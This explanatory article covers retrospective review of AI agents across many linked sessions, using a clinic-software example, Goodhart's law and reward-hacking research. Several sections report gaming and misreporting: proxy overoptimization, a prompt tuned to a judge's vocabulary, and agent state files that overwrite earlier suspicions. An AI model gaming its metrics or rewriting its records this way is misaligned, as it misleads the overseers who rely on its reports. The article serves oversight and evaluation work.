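# Arc-level retrospective review of AI agents: checking over many sessions whether an agent is improving the right things

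## What it means to review an arc of agent sessions

Arc-level retrospective review looks back over many linked runs of an AI agent to check whether the agent has been working on the right things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a system based on a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and taking actions, such as running code or sending a message, until it meets a stopping condition. People now give such systems jobs that last days or weeks, and some agents revise their own tools, instructions or code along the way. Over that time, an agent can do every step well and still work on the wrong problem. "Arc-level" is a descriptive label with no settled usage in the literature. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), for instance, uses "arcs" for groups of four to six linked sessions in a test of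 agent memory.

Suppose a company that sells appointment software to medical clinics has an agent maintain it. In one month the agent closes forty tickets for problems such as a slow export, a misaligned button and a date in the wrong format. A senior engineer reads ten of the sessions and finds no problems with the agent's work. In each one, the agent reproduces the bug, writes a small fix, adds a test and explains itself clearly. During the same month, the software keeps losing about thirty confirmed appointments a week because a booking disappears when a patient changes their phone number. Patients arrive to find they have no slot, and receptionists sort it out by phone. Three of the forty tickets mention the missing bookings, all vaguely. Each time, the agent tries and fails to reproduce the bug, then closes the ticket as "cannot reproduce", which the company's rules allow.

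Closing any one of those three tickets is defensible, but together they point to a single fault that causes the clinics more trouble than the other thirty-seven tickets combined. Someone who reads sessions one at a time has no particular reason to compare the three.

### Sessions, arcs and the improvement loop

A session is one continuous run of an agent, which ends when the agent stops or fills its context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Its transcript is the record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of the agent's actions and their results, within one session or across several. An arc is a series of linked sessions in which an agent pursues one aim or keeps improving one system. The forty tickets form an arc because they all help maintain one product, unlike forty unrelated requests from forty customers.

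Many arcs contain an improvement loop, the repeated cycle in which an agent finds a fault, chooses a change, tests it and keeps or drops it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of agents that improve programs, gives an example. After round k, the researchers keep a state S_k = (π_k, M_k, N_k), which consists of the program, the runtime checks the agent has written for it, and the agent's notes. The agent's own configuration stays fixed. In several of the test domains, the final program comes from a relay of three generations, each with three parallel sessions of 40 tool calls, and versions are selected using validation runs. These linked sessions share one aim, so they form a small arc. In such a design, the notes can carry a mistaken view of what needs fixing into later sessions.

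"Loop" can also mean the smaller cycle of reasoning and acting by which an agent carries out a task. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) distinguishes this cycle from the loop in which a change the agent makes to itself shapes the next round. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, make a similar distinction for office work, between delivering the current report and changing how the agent produces later ones. *AREX-2* (2026) uses "self-improvement" only for the ability to turn extra rounds of work into a better solution within a single task. Such a task can be long, but somebody has already set it, whereas over an arc the agent often has to choose its next task.

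### Where a wrong choice of problem enters

The loop has six steps: observe, diagnose, choose, change, test and keep. Some published descriptions have fewer steps. In the basic loop that *Rehearse* (2026) describes for agents that run machine-learning experiments, the agent proposes a change, tests it in a full training run and keeps it only if the score rises. *Blind to What They Can Fix* describes rounds of execution, revision and validation. Neither description makes choosing the problem a separate step, so that choice is easy to overlook.

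The clinic agent observes its product through the ticket queue. Most of the lost appointments never reach the queue, since a receptionist would rather rebook a patient than write a report. The agent then has to diagnose the problems it does see, and its diagnosis determines what it tries to improve. Xu and colleagues imagine an agent whose reports keep missing their deadline because it discovers inconsistent inputs too late. Checking the sources earlier may help this agent more than a stronger drafting model. If it diagnosed the problem as "slow writing", it would work on the wrong component, and might speed up its drafting but still miss deadlines.

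The clinic agent goes wrong at the third step, when it chooses which tickets to work on. It picks the ones it can reproduce, because those are the ones it can close with a fix. Poor observation and poor diagnosis make this choice more likely, but the third step sets the direction of the work, and no later step checks it. The agent changes the code behind the slow export and tests whether the export now runs fast. The test correctly passes, and the company keeps the change without anyone having compared the slow export with the lost appointments.

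Let m be the score the loop uses to decide which changes to keep, and let a change c turn the system s into s + c. The plain rule keeps c only if m(s + c) > m(s). If a fault has no effect on m, repairing it leaves m unchanged, so the rule discards the repair, however much users would gain from it. If m is the number of tickets closed in a month, the score would fall, because two days spent looking for the lost appointments would mean several fewer tickets closed.

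Another round does not help if the agent reads the same queue again. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes a loop for improving language models after their initial training, notes that when scores stop rising, the model may have exhausted a capability, or the loop may be measuring that capability in an uninformative way. It proposes changing what the loop observes once progress stalls. That seems sensible, but it would not prompt a second look at the clinic agent, which closes about ten tickets every week and never stalls.

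*Rehearse* describes a "confidence cliff" in automated machine-learning research, in which a loop's judgment of what to try next becomes firmer but less reliable as its successes accumulate. Whether this also happens in ticket work is an open question. The survey by Chen and colleagues also discusses an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which argues that current systems are far along in execution but lag in choosing which problems matter. The survey explicitly uses the essay as a frame and not as evidence, which seems right for a developer's account of its own systems.

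All thirty-seven fixes are real, so this case differs from a progress mirage, in which changes accepted as improvements leave the measured outcome unchanged or worse.

### Reviewing an action, a session and an arc

| Level | Question for the reviewer | Evidence needed | Errors out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Was this step correct and permitted? | The tool call, its result, the permissions in force | Steps that look harmless singly and do damage in sequence |
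| Session | Did the agent do the task in front of it, by sound means? | The full transcript, file changes, test results | A badly chosen task; a fault that recurs across sessions |
| Arc | Did the work as a whole bring about what it was for, and which problems got none of it? | Comparable records of many sessions, and outcomes measured outside them | The exact step that caused a failure, unless the reviewer reopens the session; faults that left no mark in any record |

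Reviewing a session already shows a lot that a final score doesn't. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents as computer architects, notes that two agents can reach the same final performance by very different work. One analyses the workload, builds a local experiment loop and revises its design on the evidence, while another skips these steps and submits only a final artifact. To tell them apart, the benchmark records the prompt, tool calls, simulator observations, file differences, build logs and the timing of each step. But a benchmark sets the task, so even a reviewer with the whole record has no reason to ask whether the task was worth doing.

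Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team operates, across 8,537 turns (a user's message and the agent's reply), 4,393 sessions and 1,136 users. They evaluated it at levels ranging from a single model or tool call, through a turn and a conversation, up to a user's whole engagement, which includes all of that user's conversations and what the user did afterwards. Failures to deliver an answer affected 3.6% of turns, 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users, so a team that looked only at turns would underestimate how many users had the problem.

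Some signals appear only across sessions. After a failed SharpInsight session, the user's next session repeated the request 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% after a successful one. But the reviewer can't tell from a repeated request which step failed, and still has to check the individual calls. Ren and Ahn note that, in general, higher levels are closer to what users value, but the evidence there is sparser and arrives later. They also had a language model examine 107 sessions in detail. The checks flagged 55 sessions in total, but those that tested whether the agent had run correctly flagged only 6. Ren and Ahn judged that the most serious problems were in the design of the job, which let a prompt of one or two characters start a report of more than ten thousand characters.

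All of this is observational data from one agent working in Chinese. The top level also follows a user, whereas an arc follows an agent's aim. The figures are good evidence that failures change in size and kind with the unit of analysis, but not that a reviewer of an arc will spot a badly chosen problem.

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris (1982) described the same trade-off among managers of people in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. Local supervisors use information that is concrete and detailed about causes, but hard to compare across settings. Top managers need abstract, quantitative indicators, which allow comparison but represent results without the processes behind them. A reviewer of an arc likewise needs both kinds of information. Counts across the forty sessions let the reviewer notice that three closures belong together, and the three transcripts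 are needed to work out why the agent could not reproduce the fault.

### Looking back, as opposed to live monitoring

A monitor is a mechanism that watches an agent's records and raises an alarm. If it works while the agent runs, it can also interrupt the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session. Retrospective review cannot do this, because by the time anyone reads through the clinic agent's month of sessions, the appointments have already been lost. But the reviewer has evidence that did not exist during the run, such as whether a later session undid an earlier fix, or whether the weekly count of lost appointments changed.

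Timing alone does not separate the two activities. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reports that an OpenAI system for internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, assigns each a severity level and alerts a team. Although this review happens afterward, its purpose is still to catch a bad interaction. The clinic agent would probably not trigger an alert, since it broke no rule and each interaction was acceptable.

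### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Reviewing an arc can raise questions about the goal itself, which testing a bug fix cannot. Argyris also gave this kind of questioning a name, double-loop learning. He wrote that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, which requires that it also recognise when it can't. In single-loop learning, it corrects errors under a goal that nobody questions, as a thermostat does when it turns the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees. Double-loop learning extends to the underlying objectives and policies, the equivalent of "the thermostat questioning its order".

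A budget system illustrates the difference between single-loop and double-loop learning. If a department misses its objectives and someone can remove the cause without reconsidering them, the error will very likely be corrected. If correcting it means reconsidering the objectives or getting someone into trouble, Argyris expected people to have much more difficulty even identifying the error. He classed most control mechanisms as single-loop, including audits of the quality controls themselves.

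Argyris described a case from his own consulting. The top managers of a large newspaper treated one another as rivals, and most of them insisted that a clear structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. Argyris doubted it but helped them get the technical advice they wanted. A year later, certain errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained and the new financial system now hid them. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry came to admit this. Similarly, a dashboard showing forty closed tickets could hide a fault in appointment software.

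Most published improvement loops appear to be single-loop in this sense. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. They distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement. They see the main safety stakes in closed loops that modify their own evaluators, because nothing outside the system then fixes what "better" means. Retrospective review is more cautious than letting the agent question its own goal. The agent's loop stays single, and a reviewer outside it asks whether the goal was right.

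Argyris was explaining people, who withhold bad news, protect themselves and hold on to habits they can no longer see. His distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning can apply to an agent with none of these traits, since a fixed rule for keeping changes is enough to leave a goal unexamined. But his account of why organisations avoid double-loop questions does not establish that agents avoid them for similar reasons.

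Not every badly spent month calls for double-loop learning. If the software company asked its agent to keep bookings reliable, the goal was sound, but the queue was a poor guide to which work would serve it. The company then needs to correct the choice of work and keep the goal. If the company asked the agent to clear the queue, the agent did its job, and the company has to reconsider the instruction. The forty transcripts could look almost the same in either case.

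## Stating the target before reading the record

The reviewer can't determine from the transcripts what the clinic agent's work was for, so they have to ask the people involved and should write down the answer before opening the first session.

The order matters because transcripts include the agent's own account of what was important. Someone who starts from the clinic agent's explanations will probably ask whether it closed the forty tickets well. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes the same problem in automated evaluators, which are "trapped inside the narrative the agent constructs" if they read only what the agent wrote. If the agent writes that the metrics improved, such an evaluator can assess the sentence but can't check whether it is true. Over the six weeks that Park and Choi followed one deployment, the loop accepted every evaluated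 cycle under a criterion that rewarded analysis, while outcomes in the world stagnated.

That is one deployment, and its evaluators were language models. The trap may be weaker for human reviewers because they can phone a clinic, but they still need a reason to call. A written target such as "confirmed appointments stay confirmed" gives them that reason, even if nobody yet suspects a fault.

Some aims become clear only after the reviewer has read the work. The reviewer can therefore revise the stated target later, as long as they date and explain each change and keep the first version. Others can then check whether the reviewer changed the target to match what the agent achieved.

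### What a target statement contains

A usable statement covers six things. The software company might fill it in like this for its coding agent:

| Part | Entry for the clinic agent |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A patient who confirms an appointment still has it on the day. Lost confirmed appointments fall from about thirty a week to fewer than two. |
| Who is to benefit | Patients first, then receptionists. |
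| Constraints | An engineer approves any change to live bookings. The agent never copies patient records into its notes. |
| Time scale | Count losses weekly and judge the trend over eight weeks. An investigation may take two weeks without closing a ticket. |
| Proxies in use | Tickets closed (omits faults nobody reports); automated tests (omit faults nobody has thought of); export time (says nothing about bookings). |
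| Signs that the target is wrong | Losses fall to almost zero, but receptionists spend as long as before repairing schedules by phone. |

The outcome happens in the clinics, and the company can count it without reading anything the agent wrote. A target of "improve reliability" would be too loose, because almost any of the thirty-seven fixes would satisfy it. Without the time scale, a reviewer could mistake slow work, such as two weeks of searching for the lost appointments, for idleness.

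The statement also records what each proxy leaves out. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of measured qualities must put too little effort into the unmeasured ones.

The outcome measure needs the same scrutiny. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, advises researchers to state what their independent evaluation actually measures and not to treat it as infallible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, checks training scores against the unanimous verdicts of three language models from different families, and describes the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. The clinics' count of lost appointments is also incomplete, because some receptionists rebook patients without recording why.

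The last row is the hardest to fill in because the company has to imagine meeting its goal and still being disappointed. It's also the only row that raises the double-loop question of whether the goal was right. If bookings stop getting lost but receptionists are still on the phone all day, something else was taking up their time.

### How a proxy comes apart from its target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less informative when people optimise for it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and imagine a decision-maker who can't observe G and so keeps only the options whose M reaches some threshold.

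Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the metric M equals the goal G plus a random error ε, choosing the option with the highest M favours options with lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which is only imperfectly correlated with ability. Likewise, when an agent tries twenty versions of a fix and keeps the top scorer, that score is probably due in part to luck. If G and ε are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the goal still rises with the metric, but on average only half of the winner's lead over the mean score is real.

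In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the measure and the target holds over the usual range and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Similarly, clinics are happier when a ticket closes in a day than in a week, but a ticket that closes in under a minute probably wasn't investigated.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone's intervention changes the link between metric and goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the scores without teaching the pupils anything. Even if reliable software usually produces few open tickets, the clinic agent could lower the count by merging duplicates without improving the software.

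Adversarial Goodhart involves another actor with different goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment. An agent rewarded for each closed ticket could open trivial tickets just to close them.

These mechanisms often occur together, and reviewers can rarely tell from a rising count which one caused it. But they need different checks. Retesting the winning version on fresh cases corrects for luck but not for merged tickets.

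El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how likely very large gaps between metric and goal are, which is the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. A reviewer will seldom know that distribution, so it seems wise to plan for harm as well as wasted effort.

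These mechanisms aren't needed to explain the clinic agent's bad month, because the ticket queue was a poor guide even before anyone optimized for it.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Let J₁ be the total under the proxy and J₂ the total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

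J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but is a loss. If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these results at 1 and 2. This proxy is hackable because the robot can raise its score while producing a result the owner values less. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never comes with a lower true value, so the proxy is unhackable. But the robot can still earn the maximum score without ever cleaning the kitchen. An unhackable proxy therefore does not prevent neglect, which was the problem at the clinics.

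Even this limited safety is rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if Π contains every policy, including those that choose at random, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. If Π is instead a finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't value them all equally. An agent choosing among five candidate patches looks more like the finite case, though the number of candidates grows over a long arc.

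Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no agent would ever come across it. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

### What happens as optimisation continues

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised against a flawed proxy. They worked with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 generation against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

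In one of their methods, best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. The set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

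Later work finds the same rise and fall in other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubric scores, in which a judge checks an answer against a list of criteria. In one medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It adds that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time.

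*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues could not pin down. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. Once K exceeds about log M, optimising further draws no more information from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

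These experiments all train or select from a single model, whereas an agent working through an arc more often edits instructions and code. Wahi argues that a saved prompt can cause the same failure, and cites a case from his own production work. Without any training, an edit to a prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. We can't tell from one case how common this is.

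A target statement can include a warning sign in advance. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below suggests over-optimisation. The method depends on measuring the true outcome regularly, and both series have to vary. At the clinics, with about ten closed tickets and thirty lost appointments every week, both series would be nearly flat and their correlation would mean very little.

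### How every accepted update can make an agent worse

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat agents as computer programs and ask what an automated gate can guarantee when it decides which updates to accept. J is the true score. A gate is sound if it accepts only updates that raise J, and complete if it accepts every update that raises J. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for all possible programs. They do this by constructing an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

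Real test suites avoid this problem by setting a time limit and considering a finite number of proposals. A gate can then check every proposal, and its guarantees hold again, but only for the time-limited score. Proposition 2 shows what can still go wrong over several rounds.

Take six tasks and a limit of T steps per task. The true score J counts the tasks that a program eventually answers correctly, however long it takes. The time-limited score J_T counts only correct answers that arrive within T steps. The first version, p₀, answers all six tasks correctly, but always waits T + 1 steps before answering. Each update then makes one late task fast and another late task wrong:

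| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Time-limited score J_T | True score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

In the first update, task 6 goes from a late answer to a wrong one. Both score zero under the time limit, so the gate records no loss there, records a gain on task 1, and accepts the update. For 2k tasks, k such updates raise the time-limited score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k. The pair p₀ and p₃ also makes the time-limited score a hackable proxy under Skalse and colleagues' definition, although no program here tries to fool the gate.

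Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for everyday rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger budget. In this construction, a little over 2T steps is enough for the late answers to count. But the reviewer also has to rerun old versions, because p₃ tested alone under the longer limit still scores 3 and seems unchanged. The loss appears only when p₀ takes the same test and scores 6. A company using this rule therefore has to keep earlier versions of its agent working. No single larger budget is enough for every case, since one could build the same chain around the new limit.

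The proposition proves that such a chain can exist. Moser and colleagues chose the programs to show this, so the result doesn't estimate how often or how fast real agents drift this way. They don't determine how quickly drift could grow if an agent adapted to the schedule of re-evaluations. They also state that their impossibility results don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates in restricted settings. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, though the person's judgment may still be unreliable.

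Whether p₃ is worse than p₀ depends on what the tasks are for. The true score gives a late answer full credit. That may be right for an overnight report, but a receptionist with a patient at the desk can't use a booking check that takes an hour. If answers lose all their value after T steps, the time-limited score is the target, and every update in the table was progress. The right credit for a late answer can't be worked out from the scores, so it has to be specified in the target statement.

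### When users, operators and developers want different things

The clinics use the appointment software, the software company operates the agent, and another company may have developed the underlying model. Their aims can conflict even if nobody is gaming a metric. The reviewer should write a separate outcome for each party, and one for the patients, who are affected by the agent but have no say over it.

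A reviewer can use Skalse and colleagues' definition to find the conflicts that matter, though they did not propose it for this purpose. The definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so J₁ can stand for what the clinics want and J₂ for what the company wants. The reviewer then looks for two realistic courses of action that the parties rank in opposite orders. Suppose the agent could close forty tickets in a month while the clinics keep losing thirty appointments a week, or close twenty while the losses stop. The clinics prefer the second outcome, but the company may prefer the first if its contract pays per closed ticket. If the parties rank every realistic option compatibly, the reviewer can note the difference in their aims and move on.

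For each real conflict, the statement should record which party's aim takes priority, who decided that, and when. Averaging the aims into one score would hide whose aim was given lower priority. Some demands should be listed as constraints rather than aims. For example, if the model's developer forbids the agent to copy patient records into its prompts, that rule may slow the search for the lost appointments. The reviewer should note both the rule and its effect so that nobody later mistakes the delay for poor work.

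Sometimes nobody has decided whether to judge the agent's work by what it does for the clinics or for the company. The reviewer then writes "undecided" and assesses the month once for each. Forty closed tickets may be a good result for the company and a poor one for the clinics, and the people who run the service should decide which matters more.

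## Keeping records that allow sessions to be compared

Even with a written target, forty transcripts are hard to compare with the target or with each other. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes raw agent logs as unstructured text that follows no common standard. A reviewer would have to read all forty transcripts to find out how often the clinic agent gave up on a bug. If each session also leaves a one-page record with the same fields, the reviewer can sort the records and open only the relevant transcripts.

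### What each session should leave behind

Here is a record for the second of the three sessions about missing bookings:

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Number 23 in the arc, 14 May | Logging software |
| Problem chosen | Ticket 2217, "patient came in, wasn't on the list". Area: bookings | Agent |
| Alternatives passed over | Eleven other open tickets, including a slow search page and a request for larger print | Ticket system |
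| Diagnosis | None reached. Six test bookings all stayed in place. | Agent |
| Change | No change to the code. Ticket closed as "cannot reproduce". | Version history and ticket system |
| Versions | Agent instructions, model requested, model actually used, tools, booking software | Logging software |
| Cost | 48 minutes; 610,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | Logging software |
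| Predicted effect | No clinic reports a missing booking in the next four weeks. Nothing else is at risk. | Agent, before closing the ticket |
| Measured effect, added later | Another clinic reported a missing booking nine days later. Losses stayed at about thirty a week. | Engineer, from the booking database |

The agent fills in only what it alone can supply. The ticket system copies the whole queue when the session starts, because if the agent listed the alternatives, it might mention only those that made its choice look sensible. The "area" comes from a short fixed list, so anyone who sorts the records by area will see the three tickets next to each other, even though their descriptions of the fault were vague and worded differently.

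The versions matter because an agent can seem to improve when somebody has only given it a better model. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. The format also records the version of the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and can link a session to the code it changed. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software vendor, and describe the design but don't report on its use. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) adds tool versions and the settings that control randomness in the model's output.

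A reviewer can check an edit's predicted effect against later results. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had one agent edit a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. For every edit, the editing agent recorded the evidence of failure, the supposed cause, the fix, the tasks it expected to repair and the tasks it might break. The system then compared these predictions with the next round's results on 89 tasks. On average, 33.7% of the predicted repairs happened, and the agent had predicted 51.4% of the repairs that did happen. Random guessing would have achieved 6.5% and 10.6%.

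The agent was much worse at predicting harm. Only 11.8% of the breakages it predicted happened, and it foresaw only 11.1% of the breakages that occurred, about twice what guessing would achieve. These figures come from one campaign with one model, but they suggest that an entry of "nothing else is at risk" in an agent's record is weak evidence that a change is safe.

Neither format has a dedicated field for the alternatives the agent passed over. A team debugging single changes doesn't need one, but someone reviewing an arc does, to see which problems the agent kept leaving in the queue.

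### Append-only logs, computed views and handoff by file

An append-only log accepts new entries and never lets anyone change or remove old ones. An engineer corrects a mistake by adding a new entry. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, the log is the agent's only memory of its sessions, and every entry has a number and a timestamp. A view is a summary that software computes from the log, such as the current status of each ticket. Anyone who doubts a view can recompute it, and a reviewer with a new question can compute a new view from the old entries.

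Suppose the clinic agent instead keeps a status file with one line about bookings. In the first week the line reads "possible lost bookings, cause unknown". After the second failed attempt the agent replaces it with "probably user error at one clinic", and by the end of the month it reads "no known booking faults". Each version may honestly summarize what the agent concluded that day. But a reviewer who opens the file in June sees only the last version, which suggests a month without booking faults, and the agent starts its next session from the same line. A log would have shown that the agent raised a suspicion and then dropped it without new evidence.

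A goal can change in the same way. If the agent overwrites "keep bookings reliable" with "clear the queue", forty closed tickets look like success because a reviewer can't see that the goal changed.

Park and Choi call a state file that an agent can edit in place a "lie generator" and recommend append-only logs, with views computed from those logs. One rule in their deployment required every cycle to begin with reading a ledger of arriving users and computing how many days the figures had been flat. The agent could not shorten that count by describing its work differently.

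They also recommend that sessions hand over their work through files. A long arc doesn't fit in one session's context, and if each session passes on only a summary of its conversation, details disappear and mistakes accumulate. Park and Choi keep the work products, ledgers, views and next steps in files. When their evaluator rejects a cycle, it writes a file that the next session must read first. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) uses a similar method for handoffs between different coding agents, with a log that records who produced each event and in which workspace. The clinic company could keep a file of every ticket closed as "cannot reproduce" and have the agent read it before choosing its next task. The agent would then have seen the first two reports by the time the third arrived.

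Park and Choi offer all of this as design notes from one deployment, not as tested results. Their controlled experiment varied what the evaluator could see and did not test logs or handoffs separately. Other papers show that such logs work as software, which does not establish whether they help a reviewer find more faults. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a toolkit for building coding agents, records interactions as unchangeable events. In *ESAA*, dos Santos Filho (2026) reports two small projects completed using such a log, with 49 and 86 events. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds its state by replaying the log, but discusses self-improving agents only as a possibility.

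### What the records of Organon can show

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reviewer can learn from detailed records. The Organon agent, from Huawei, searches for better programs and revises its own search methods, tools and memory between batches of attempts. It ran once on each of 21 tasks, with up to 100 attempts per task, and a fixed evaluator scored the candidate programs.

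Ahmed and colleagues had the agent's complete session and those of the worker agents that wrote the candidates. They also had the agent's stated diagnosis for each component it defined, a record of when it switched components on or off, and each candidate's score and parent program. They divided a revision into five stages: the agent proposes it, defines it, activates it, uses it in later search, and sees the results. They counted only revisions that were used. This excluded, for example, a new branch of code that the agent recognised as unreachable before activating the revision. Counting everything the agent wrote would have overstated how much it changed.

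The records show that the agent first revised itself after a median of four attempts and activated a median of 11 revisions per run. In 12 of the 21 runs, it explicitly withdrew an earlier revision. The records also reveal faults that the scores did not. In one run, the agent had planned a mix of attempt types, but 28 of 32 attempts went to "repair". In another, a rule meant to keep the strongest candidates had kept the five weakest. The agent found both faults in its own records and corrected them, but Ahmed and colleagues found a sign error it had missed, which distorted how it assigned work in one run.

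It is much harder to say what any one revision achieved. For each run, Ahmed and colleagues calculate the share of improvement that came after the first revision:

ρ = (f_T − f_k) / (f_T − f_0)

Here f_0 is the starting score, f_k is the best score before the first revision, and f_T is the final best. On a sliding-puzzle task the score went from 421,902 to 428,478 before the first revision and finished at 627,876, so 97% of the gain came after that revision (ρ = 0.97). This is weak evidence that the revisions helped, because the first one came after a single attempt, with almost the whole budget left. A search that improved steadily without revising anything would also have made nearly all its progress after that point.

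Ahmed and colleagues do not estimate the effect of single revisions because each task had only one run, in which revisions accumulated and interacted, and several improvements followed more than one change at once. Separating the effects would take repeated runs with and without a given revision, which they leave to future work. Similarly, the last row of the clinic record shows what happened after a session but not whether the session caused it.

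### How many sessions to read

If a share p of sessions contains some pattern, a randomly chosen session lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n such sessions all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the pattern at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a pattern at least once, a reviewer has to read 59 sessions if it occurs in 5% of them, and 149 if it occurs in 2%. The number of sessions needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the fraction of sessions containing the pattern. Reading 59 sessions and finding nothing is good evidence against a 5% pattern, but a reviewer would miss a 1% pattern in a sample that size more than half the time.

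The formula assumes that sessions are drawn at random from a large collection and that the reviewer always recognises the pattern. A reviewer who recognises it only half the time needs 119 sessions for a 5% pattern. The reviewer may also need to see the pattern more than once. Each of the clinic agent's closures looks defensible on its own, so a reviewer needs at least two to compare, which raises the sample for a 5% pattern from 59 sessions to 93.

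The senior engineer read ten of the forty clinic sessions. If the engineer picked them at random, there was a 41% chance of missing all three sessions about lost bookings and only a 15% chance of seeing two or more. Finding no problems in those ten was therefore weak evidence about the month as a whole.

Random samples let a reviewer estimate how common something is, but the reviewer spends most of the reading time on routine work and often misses rare faults. The reviewer should save the random seed and the list of selected sessions, as the auditing tool *A²E* (2026) does for the tasks it samples. Others can then check that nobody redrew the sample until it looked better.

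In a stratified sample, the reviewer divides the sessions into groups and draws from each. If the clinic company grouped tickets by how they were closed, the three marked "cannot reproduce" would form one group, and a reviewer could read all three plus seven others. The reviewer would then find the pattern while still reading only ten sessions. But lost bookings would make up 30% of the sample and only 7.5% of the month's sessions, so the reviewer has to weight each group by its real size before quoting an overall rate. The choice of groups also matters, since grouping by week would have helped much less.

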